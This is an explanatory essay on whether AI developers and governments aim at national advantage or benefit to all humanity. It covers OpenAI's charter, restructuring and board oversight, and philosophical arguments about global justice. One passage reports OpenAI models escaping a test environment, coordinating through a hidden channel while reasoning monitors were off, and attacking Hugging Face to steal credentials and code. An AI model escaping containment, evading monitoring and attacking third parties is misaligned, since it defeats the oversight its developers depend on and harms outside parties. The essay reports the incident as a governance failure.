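# National advantage or benefit to all of humanity: what AI developers and governments are aiming at

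## The two goals and four questions to ask of any actor

Several of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say they exist to benefit all of humanity, while their home governments speak more often of staying ahead of other countries. The most important companies here are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The most capable models currently come from companies in the United States and China, which makes those two countries the leading states in AI.

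OpenAI, the American frontier developer behind ChatGPT, has the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two of its leaders also set the company the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

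The US government had described its own purpose a year earlier. "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", the White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, and victory would bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". (American officials have since changed the vocabulary. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, and a week later he signed the order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. The technology is the same.)

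The government's goal is national competitiveness, meaning that the state's own firms, economy and military are ahead of those of other states. The company's goal is broad benefit, meaning material gains that reach people in general, including those who neither own AI companies nor live in the leading states. A technology that made every American richer but left everyone else where they were would greatly help US competitiveness without achieving broad benefit.

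The two goals can advance together for a long time. If researchers in one country use AI to find a cheap malaria drug, their country gains an industry and patients elsewhere gain a treatment. But competitiveness is relative: one state can be ahead only if another is behind. Sooner or later, something that would help people abroad will also help a rival, and somebody will have to choose between the two goals. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that the incentives around commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

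### Who comes first

There are at least four positions on whom AI should serve, ranging from the narrowest to the widest. Putting shareholders first is the legal default for an ordinary company. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, directors of a conventional corporation may consider the interests of workers, customers or the public only to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The court said everyone else counts "only instrumentally", as quoted in Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

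A government that answers to voters will tend to put citizens first, and the American plan names "the American people" as the winners. The White House also wants to export American AI to allies and partners and to build "an enduring global alliance", while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. The longer introduction, which the think tank CNAS (2025) excerpted, states that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". People who defend this allies-first position often speak of allied democracies, though an ally need not be a democracy. The most inclusive position treats everyone equally, wherever they live and whatever they own.

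All four are rankings of whose interests come first when interests conflict, so those ranked lower can still benefit. A shareholders-first firm may leave hundreds of millions of customers better off, and a citizens-first government may give generously abroad. People also defend one position as a means to another, for instance by arguing that democracies must lead now if everyone is to gain later. That is a prediction about what the winners will do, and it needs evidence.

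### Where the promise to everyone came from

The promise of benefit for all is older than most AI companies' charters. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online summary of the book's pages on collaboration, Bostrom favored agreeing on this early because nobody yet knew who stood to gain most. The drawback of agreeing early was that few people yet thought the matter important.

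Large companies adopted milder wording soon afterwards. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed a non-profit forum, the Partnership on AI. DeepMind's co-founder introduced it on the laboratory's behalf in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), which gives the forum's purposes as openness and accountability. In the first of its *Tenets*, the Partnership pledges to seek to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The pledge dates from the launch, when ShortList's *Google, Facebook and fellow tech giants unite to decide Artificial Intelligence ethics* quoted it and noted that OpenAI was absent.

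About four months later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Its staff had condensed a long list of published views on AI into draft principles and surveyed the attendees before they arrived. At the conference, small groups rewrote the drafts, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Each of the 23 principles that remained had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

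Three of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern who should gain from AI. Principle 14, "Shared Benefit", uses the same words as the companies' tenet: AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", goes further and calls for the wealth AI creates to "benefit all of humanity". Principle 23, which is close to Bostrom's text, reserves superintelligence for "the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Only principle 23 bears directly on a state wanting AI for its own advantage. The principle on races is about development teams not cutting corners on safety, and the one on arms races covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

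Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, explained the purpose of such a statement to Conn (2018) in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. Some person, company or nation will get the technology first, he said, and the principle is meant to let them know in advance that "It's not yours." He thought the content was fairly obvious and cared more about the timing. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the point was to establish the expectation "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported shared prosperity for a different reason. He told the institute that people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies, so sharing the gains would also make AI safer.

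Objections came quickly, and most were about vagueness. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted Conn's readers to add that the shared benefit principle applies regardless of what a person or country can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that "as many people as possible" could allow a large benefit to many people to excuse serious harm to a few. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, probably made the most damaging objection. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, he observed that subsistence payments to people who had lost their jobs to AI, alongside enormous wealth for others, could satisfy principles 14 and 15. He is right about the wording, which doesn't specify a minimum benefit or how large a share people should get. OpenAI's 2018 charter turned a conference principle into a company's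 description of its own duty, saying that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but it still didn't specify how much people should receive.

### Aim and effect

An actor's aim is what it is trying to bring about, which can easily differ from its effect on people. Suppose a company in a leading state sells a translation app in poorer countries for $2 a month. It has 10 million users, mostly market traders, migrants and hospital patients, and each costs it 80 cents a month to serve. Half of them would pay up to $7 a month and the other half no more than $3. The company makes a profit of $12 million a month. The users get a consumer surplus, the value they receive beyond what they pay, of $30 million a month, or $5 for each user in the first half and $1 for each in the second. Nobody at the company has to care about the users for them to benefit this much, because it charges $2 to match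 a competitor's price.

Now suppose a charity's founders want everyone on Earth to have a translator, and they give their app away. But the app needs a recent phone and a fast connection, it handles few African or South Asian languages, and only 200,000 people use it. If each of them values it at $5 a month, the charity creates $1 million of benefit a month, a thirtieth of what the company's customers gain.

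Effects show who has gained so far, and on those figures the company's aim looks irrelevant. But aims matter for predicting what an actor will do once its incentives change. Suppose the company's competitor closes. The company can now charge $6, lose the 5 million users who will not pay that much, and raise its monthly profit from $12 million to $26 million. Its users' surplus drops from $30 million to $5 million. The company still aims for profit, but competition no longer aligns that aim with its users' interests. A company whose directors had bound themselves to serve those users might have kept the price at $2. The home government could also ban exports to a country that had sided with a rival, and the traders there would lose the app whatever the company wanted.

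*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares a historical example of each kind, both from private businesses. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other practitioners for more than three generations to protect their trade. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other manufacturers use the patent without royalties, and the belt has since saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary sales can spread a technology's benefits well enough when people can afford it, but they doubt that the market alone can do this for AI.

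### The four questions

Any promise of benefit, whether it comes from an American company, a Chinese ministry or a public laboratory, is open to the same four questions:

1. Who is named as the beneficiary?
2. What do they receive?
3. Which interest prevails in a conflict?
4. Who can enforce the promise?

Reading a promise closely usually answers the question of who is meant to benefit. "As many people as possible" is a weaker phrase than "all of humanity", because it leaves the speaker to judge what is possible. Even a promise to benefit everyone can reach fewer people in practice. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised OpenAI on its charitable work, reported questions about how the company would carry out its mission in a world where "all" too often "ends up meaning 'some'".

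The benefit people receive may be a cheap service, a free tool, income, a share of ownership, protection from harm, or a say in decisions. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four goals behind calls to "democratise" AI, and warns that they sometimes conflict. These are wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and wider control over governance. The form of the benefit also matters. For example, the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot raise the price of copies that people already hold, but the holders need computers powerful enough to run it.

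Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count a good or service as a material benefit only if a person is actually in a position to use it, so the bare opportunity is not enough. Two billion people have no internet access, so a free chatbot gives them nothing directly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also distinguish material benefit from protection against risk and from a right to a say in how people govern a technology. Someone can have one without the others. A farmer, for example, may use an excellent foreign model every day but have no influence over it. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that countries outside the US-Chinese contest have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

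Whose interest prevails depends partly on a company's legal form. Directors of a conventional corporation who wanted to keep the translation app at $2 would need to argue that the low price eventually serves shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, have more room. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. A Delaware court confirmed in July 2026 that they need not maximise stockholder value even when they approve a change of control; in the summary by the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), they "can and must balance". But the statute does not specify which interest should weigh most, so a PBC's directors could keep the price at $2 but could very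 likely defend charging $6 too.

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the directors of a for-profit company and can remove them, so directors who neglect the mission may lose their seats. OpenAI combines nonprofit control with the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. According to *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, a PBC, and can replace directors at any time. On safety and security matters, the directors must consider only the mission, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

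Promises to humanity tend to be weakest on enforcement, because they have so many beneficiaries and so few of them have any legal or political standing. Nobody can sue a signatory of the Asilomar principles for breaking them. In a Delaware PBC, only shareholders above a minimum holding can go to court over the balancing duty. Voters can remove a government that neglects them, but the translation app's users live abroad, and most will have neither shares in the company nor a vote in the country that regulates it.

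## Whether everyone has a moral claim to the benefits

Users of a translation app may have a moral claim on it even if they cannot sue its maker. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has such a claim on sufficiently important technologies. Their first examples are the forceps and the seat belt. The Chamberlen family kept its forceps secret, but in 1723 Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar instrument, published his design. Within a decade, forceps were part of standard medical practice. Volvo gave away the design of a seat belt that halved the overall injury rate in car accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third.

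Most companies fall between these two examples, patenting a product and selling it at a profit. The examples don't settle whether that is enough, so the case depends on the arguments that follow. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. By "advanced" they mean technologies that transform many aspects of life and could create enormous value. The claim might not apply to AI if it turned out not to be one of these technologies. They call their case *pro tanto*, meaning that the claim always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it.

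### Five arguments for a universal claim

The first argument is based on human rights. People have rights to the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care, shelter and education. When a technology is the only way or the best feasible way to secure those basics, people also have a claim to the technology. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes close to this by giving everyone a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI does not yet meet this condition in most ordinary uses, though forecasting extreme weather might.

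A company could object that human rights bind states, and that inventing something useful does not make it responsible for the world's poor. The reply is that if a state can't or won't protect its people, responsibility passes to whoever can help, which may be the company that controls the technology. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the human rights argument supports no further claim once everyone has the basics. Those basics can expand, because if AI makes much better health care normal, a decent life may come to include it.

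Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no upper limit and covers any benefit to anyone. Its strictest form, act consequentialism, requires everyone to bring about the best outcome they can, and many philosophers reject that as too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker premise: someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Advanced AI costs a great deal to build, but they answer that the sacrifice should be judged relative to the good achieved.

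Suppose a company could give 100 million pupils an AI tutor for $500 million a year, and each pupil gained $50 worth of learning. The total gain would be $5 billion, ten times the cost. But if the company's entire annual profit were $600 million, few people would call the cost small. Measuring cost against benefit therefore restores much of the demandingness that the weaker premise was meant to avoid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers also count absolute cost and that the question needs more scrutiny, but they insist that morality can require real sacrifices.

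The argument from circumstances of birth is that if it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, then luckier people have some responsibility to improve their chances, and technology is a powerful means of doing so. For example, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. Many people would agree that this is unfair but deny the responsibility, because they think such duties arise only from wrongdoing or shared institutions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly maintain their position, saying that fairness matters in ordinary moral life. Money might help as much as technology, but they defend a claim to technology on the grounds that rich countries are not transferring the money.

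This claim is a little narrower than their description of it as global and uncapped. The argument doesn't entitle a prosperous person in Zurich to anything, because that person has already had good luck, and the claim would lapse if life chances ever became equal.

The fourth argument is that nobody could build a modern AI system without knowledge and data from other people, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole and publicly funded science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that those who draw on these shared resources should give something back, and that people who contribute today, including teachers and the miners of rare earths, should get a fair return. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good don't have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers aren't passive, since they gather public knowledge on an industrial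 scale and make money from it.

It is harder to see what a developer owes a small child or a fisher on a remote island, who may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the claim may not be fully universal unless humanity also owns the earth's natural resources in common. Since nobody can trace every contribution, they recommend benefiting everyone as the best practical way to repay the debt. That seems sensible, but it leaves the size of each share open, and large contributors could argue for large shares.

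The last argument would apply even to a technology that owed nothing to outsiders. On a common view, principles of justice apply within a state because its members cooperate, because it coerces them, and because it shapes their lives whether they like it or not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see the same features in the world economy, which involves trade, treaties and sanctions. They think it falls short of even modest standards of justice, since hunger affects 650 million people and trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poorer ones. They argue that wealthy nations bear the first responsibility for changing the rules, but that developers also profit from the system and take on part of the duty when states fail to act. The resulting claim to the benefits is global but lasts only as long as the injustice.

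### What the claim would ask of AI companies

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think any one of the five arguments is decisive. They conclude that in a world like ours, everyone should receive "something significant" from advanced technology. How much people should receive depends on their unmet needs, the size of the possible benefit, who contributed, and whether states are doing their share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give no amount, so a company could accept their argument and still dispute how much it owes.

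Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also leave open how companies should share the benefits. A company could give its models away, subsidise them, or sell them at an affordable price. If publishing a model openly would be dangerous, the company could offer a safe service instead. They note that markets have already spread some consumer AI widely. But many places lack the infrastructure to run AI systems, and people whom markets have long neglected need applications designed with them. A cheaper version of an existing product may not meet that need. AI may also disrupt markets and create new inequalities. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore want companies to work with states and international organisations as well.

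On this view a company may patent its work and earn a good return, and its investors may receive more than other people. A government may presumably also serve its own citizens first. But neither the company nor the government may keep the benefits of a transformative technology for itself.

### Priority for fellow citizens

David Miller, an Oxford political philosopher, thinks the argument from birth relies on an ambiguity. In *On Nationality and Global Equality*, he points out that a trait can be "morally arbitrary" because nobody chose it or because it is irrelevant to the decision being made. Nobody chooses their eye colour, but it matters if a film script calls for a blue-eyed character. Nationality may likewise be relevant to what people owe one another, even though it is unchosen. Miller thinks it is relevant because members of a nation commit themselves to each other and expect the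 same in return, which helps to sustain democracy and social justice. He adds in *Against Global Egalitarianism* that in a world of many cultures, there is no neutral way to measure whether people's opportunities are equal.

Miller's *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005) sets limits on this priority. A government may not violate foreigners' basic rights, however much its citizens would gain. When it provides help, it may give its citizens' interests extra weight, and it has a comparatively weak duty to help foreigners if others responsible for helping them have failed to. So it could put AI tutors in all its own schools before paying for any abroad, but it could not let a company test a dangerous medical system on foreign patients to make it safe for patients at home.

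Miller imagines Ismail, a malnourished man in a refugee camp in Mogadishu, whom a donation would feed. Miller says there is some reason to give, but its strength depends on who caused Ismail's situation, who else is likely to help, and what else the donor could do with the money. Gillian Brock's *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) objects that Miller leaves it unclear how such duties compare with duties to fellow citizens. A government could use that vagueness to indefinitely put off helping foreigners.

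Miller concedes more when the technology is important enough. He was replying to Nils Holtug, a critic who had asked in *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) whether Miller's theory showed enough concern for the world's worse off. In one of Holtug's cases, a society discovers vitamins that extend life to 400 years and refuses to share them, on the grounds that people elsewhere already live well enough. Miller replies that such a discovery would change the idea of a normal human life, and so raise the minimum that everyone can claim. If AI had effects on that scale, he and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh might agree on much.

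The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that the requirements of socioeconomic justice apply only among people under the same political institutions, according to Miklosi's *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016). In his view, citizens can demand a justification for arbitrary inequalities because they must obey the law and the state makes it in their name. Foreigners can't demand the same justification for a trade barrier, because the state doesn't ask them to accept the law behind it. The state need only show that its policies "do not violate their prepolitical human rights", as quoted in Pomona College's lecture notes *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018). Nagel does recognise a minimal concern for people facing starvation, severe malnutrition or early death from easily preventable disease.

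A government following Nagel could therefore ban exports of a translation app and owe its foreign users no explanation. Withholding a cheap AI-designed malaria drug would be much harder to defend. The Pomona class was unsure why responsibility for a society's rules should matter so much, and wondered whether the theory gives people under authoritarian rule a weaker claim to equality, since they have less responsibility for the law. A government that punished foreign firms for reselling its country's AI chips would also be demanding that outsiders obey its rules, and on Nagel's own reasoning those firms could ask for a justification. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fifth argument makes a similar point about the whole world economy.

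Nagel builds on John Rawls's theory of justice within a society. Rawls himself gives foreigners a more definite claim, though a temporary one. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he says that societies with just or at least "decent" institutions must help "burdened" societies, which lack the political traditions, know-how or resources to establish such institutions. The duty ends once the burdened societies can manage their own affairs, even if they are still relatively poor. Rawls imagines two countries of equal wealth and population. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. He thinks taxing the first country to compensate the second would be unacceptable.

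By that standard, a leading state could become vastly richer through AI and owe a poorer but well-governed country only fair terms of trade. It would still have to help a burdened society build working institutions, and AI might be part of that help. But the example is persuasive largely because the pastoral country chose its path. A country that wanted an AI industry and couldn't get the chips or the capital made no such choice. Rawls would probably reply that a nation's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, and he cites resource-poor Japan and resource-rich Argentina. That reply is less convincing if a few companies control the main source of growth. John Tasioulas accepts that the duty to help should have an end point, but argues in *Global justice without end?* that Rawls sets it too low, and that the duty should secure an adequate standard of living as well as subsistence.

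### The rights of inventors and investors

Compatriot priority doesn't justify a company in putting its shareholders first, since they may live anywhere. The best defence of such a company comes from Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. He holds that people may acquire unowned things as long as this doesn't leave others worse off by depriving them of the use of those things, a condition he takes from John Locke. A person may not take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on their own terms, even to patients who need it, because the patients are no worse off than if the researcher had never made the drug.

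A company that trains a model on public text looks more like the researcher, because the text is still there for everyone else. A data centre that took a town's only water would be a different case. On Nozick's view, the company could charge whatever it liked for the model, sell it only at home or keep it to itself. Outsiders would have no right to a share, only a right not to be worse off than they would have been without the company. Citizens would have no greater right, since Nozick's wider theory also rules out taxing owners to redistribute their wealth, which leaves governments very little freedom to put their own people first.

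Even so, he limits patents. He thinks anyone who independently invents something already patented should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last only about as long as others would have needed to make the discovery themselves. The Chamberlens kept their forceps design secret, and about a century passed before Palfijn published, so a patent on forceps could have run for roughly that long. By the same rule, an AI developer whose rivals were six months behind could claim a patent of about six months.

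Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is hard to explain why inventing something should oblige everyone else to respect the inventor's exclusive claim to it, especially when many people contributed to the invention. This is a good objection to patents but a weaker one to secrecy. The Chamberlens never asked anyone to respect a patent; they kept their invention secret and charged for their services. To show that they did wrong, or that an AI company would do wrong by keeping a life-saving system to itself, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need to establish a positive duty to share. Their arguments from beneficence and human rights are the most likely to establish one, because both apply even to someone who has taken nothing from anyone.

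## OpenAI: a mission for all of humanity inside a for-profit company

OpenAI accepted a positive duty to share from the start. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had no shareholders whose returns could compete with the mission. This also gave Delaware's attorney general formal authority to enforce its promise to humanity. Although only Delaware voters elect the attorney general, the office represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*).

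### The pledge to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

The charter's most concrete commitment is therefore that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The aim is to prevent a race in the late stages of AGI development that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

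An ordinary company could hardly make such a pledge, because helping a rival to win would usually harm its shareholders. But OpenAI could avoid keeping it fairly easily, because OpenAI itself decides whether the other project shares its values and takes safety seriously. The charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on society, which gives it a permanent reason to keep competing.

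The pledge may already apply. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is roughly right, some of OpenAI's closest rivals probably have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years.

In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles that left out the pledge. The pledge is still in the charter on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require the company to follow the charter's principles, so Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now regards the pledge or how it would carry it out.

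### The profit cap and its removal

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for larger-scale research. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous, and to share the benefits with society.

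Few investments return 100 times the money put in, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. But a company that owned AGI, as the charter defines it, might well be that profitable.

OpenAI later proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. After she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring, which took effect on 28 October 2025, removed the profit cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a PBC called OpenAI Group.

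The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, and its shares were worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times that. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

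A hypothetical example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the investors' caps totaled $2 trillion. If OpenAI generated $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit could have received nothing under the caps, whereas its 26% stake would give it $260 billion. If OpenAI generated $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $18 trillion under the caps but would now receive $5.2 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added.

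The charity gave up most of a fortune that would exist only if OpenAI had unprecedented success, in exchange for money it can start spending now. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but counted getting money sooner as a real advantage. The exchange suits OpenAI less well than it would suit a charity that doubted AGI would ever be hugely profitable, because OpenAI's mission is about what happens if AGI arrives.

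The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, as Transformer reported in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In his view, the nonprofit was selling its claim on the gains if AGI went well, and "They shouldn't sell it cheap." OpenAI replied that the warrant would give the Foundation more shares if the company did extremely well. The Foundation gets nothing extra unless OpenAI grows at least tenfold from its value of about $500 billion at the time, to around $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares.

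### What the attorneys general secured

Jennings and Bonta obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting to the restructuring, and the most important ones concern control. The Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of stock, so it would still choose every director if its stake in the company fell to 10%. Fortune (2026) confused owning shares with choosing directors when it wrote that the nonprofit had ceded almost three-quarters of its control to investors and employees.

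The Foundation's percentage stake shrinks when OpenAI issues new shares. In February 2026 the company announced $110 billion of new investment on top of an existing valuation of $730 billion. Unless the Foundation received some of the new shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22.6%, still worth $190 billion.

A Safety and Security Committee of Foundation board members reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend all the company's board meetings.

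The rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions protects people from harm much better than it secures them a share of the gains. It gives a director who wants to delay a dangerous model a complete legal answer to an investor who complains about lost revenue. OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security", but any natural reading excludes the price of ChatGPT, whether there is a free version, which countries can use it and who receives the profits. On those matters the directors have only the ordinary balancing duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation.

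If OpenAI ended free access in low-income countries because those users cost more than they brought in, the safety committee would have no clear ground for objecting. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, citing the charter's commitment to broadly distributed benefits. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

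If a price rise moved $1 billion from users to the company, between a fifth and a quarter of it would belong to the Foundation as a shareholder. Humanity would be better off only if the Foundation could do more good with that share than the users could have done with the full $1 billion.

The two states also looked after their own interests. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's office counted among its successes that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". Under Bonta's agreement with OpenAI, the nonprofit also holds its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians, which fits awkwardly with a mission to benefit all of humanity.

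### The first year of oversight

The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company and its chief executive. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

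Not For Private Gain, a joint effort by the advocacy organisations Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has checked all 20 concessions against public information. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI had complied with five and presumed that it was complying with eight more. It could only presume compliance with those eight because many of the arrangements are private. It judged three potentially broken, including the mission-only rule and the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

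The most serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 copies of the models, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

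Not For Private Gain lists several earlier points at which OpenAI might have stopped its agents. In May, a team noticed agents communicating. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The monitors that normally read the models' reasoning weren't running on those evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

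The incident exposes a gap in the rule, which governs the reasons directors may consider once a decision reaches them but does not apply when staff decide that a problem is too small to report. The known decisions were made below the board, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings, so none of this shows that directors put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

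A committee of part-time directors would need staff to catch such problems, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, indicated at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the nonprofit had nobody working on AI safety research. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That reasonably describes who does the technical work, but it leaves out the nonprofit's duty to supervise that work.

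Outside scrutiny has increased a little since then. In November 2026 four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began evaluating OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also campaigns on OpenAI, had complained that the company was releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

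### Directors with two jobs

The overlap between the boards was deliberate, and OpenAI says it avoids "fragmented governance". The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was joining its board. He and Kolter are now the only ones of its 11 directors who don't also serve the company.

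*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment campaigners published in October 2026, concludes that the appointment met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It attributes the timing to public relations after the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the motive, Christiano has relevant expertise and no duty to the company's investors. But the other nine directors can outvote him and Kolter on any Foundation decision.

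Evidence from *Musk v. Altman* also revealed directors' outside interests. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all personally held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

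The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. The financial stakes give some of the people responsible for protecting the mission a private reason to favour particular deals. The stakes alone don't prove that anyone approved a bad contract, and a chip deal may well have served OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

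### The missing "safely" and the missing report

OpenAI's tax return for 2024, released in November 2025, stated its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Earlier returns included the word "safely", according to Fortune. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, was the first to notice the change and found it ominous. The software developer Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* that the wording has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit should keep its tax exemption.

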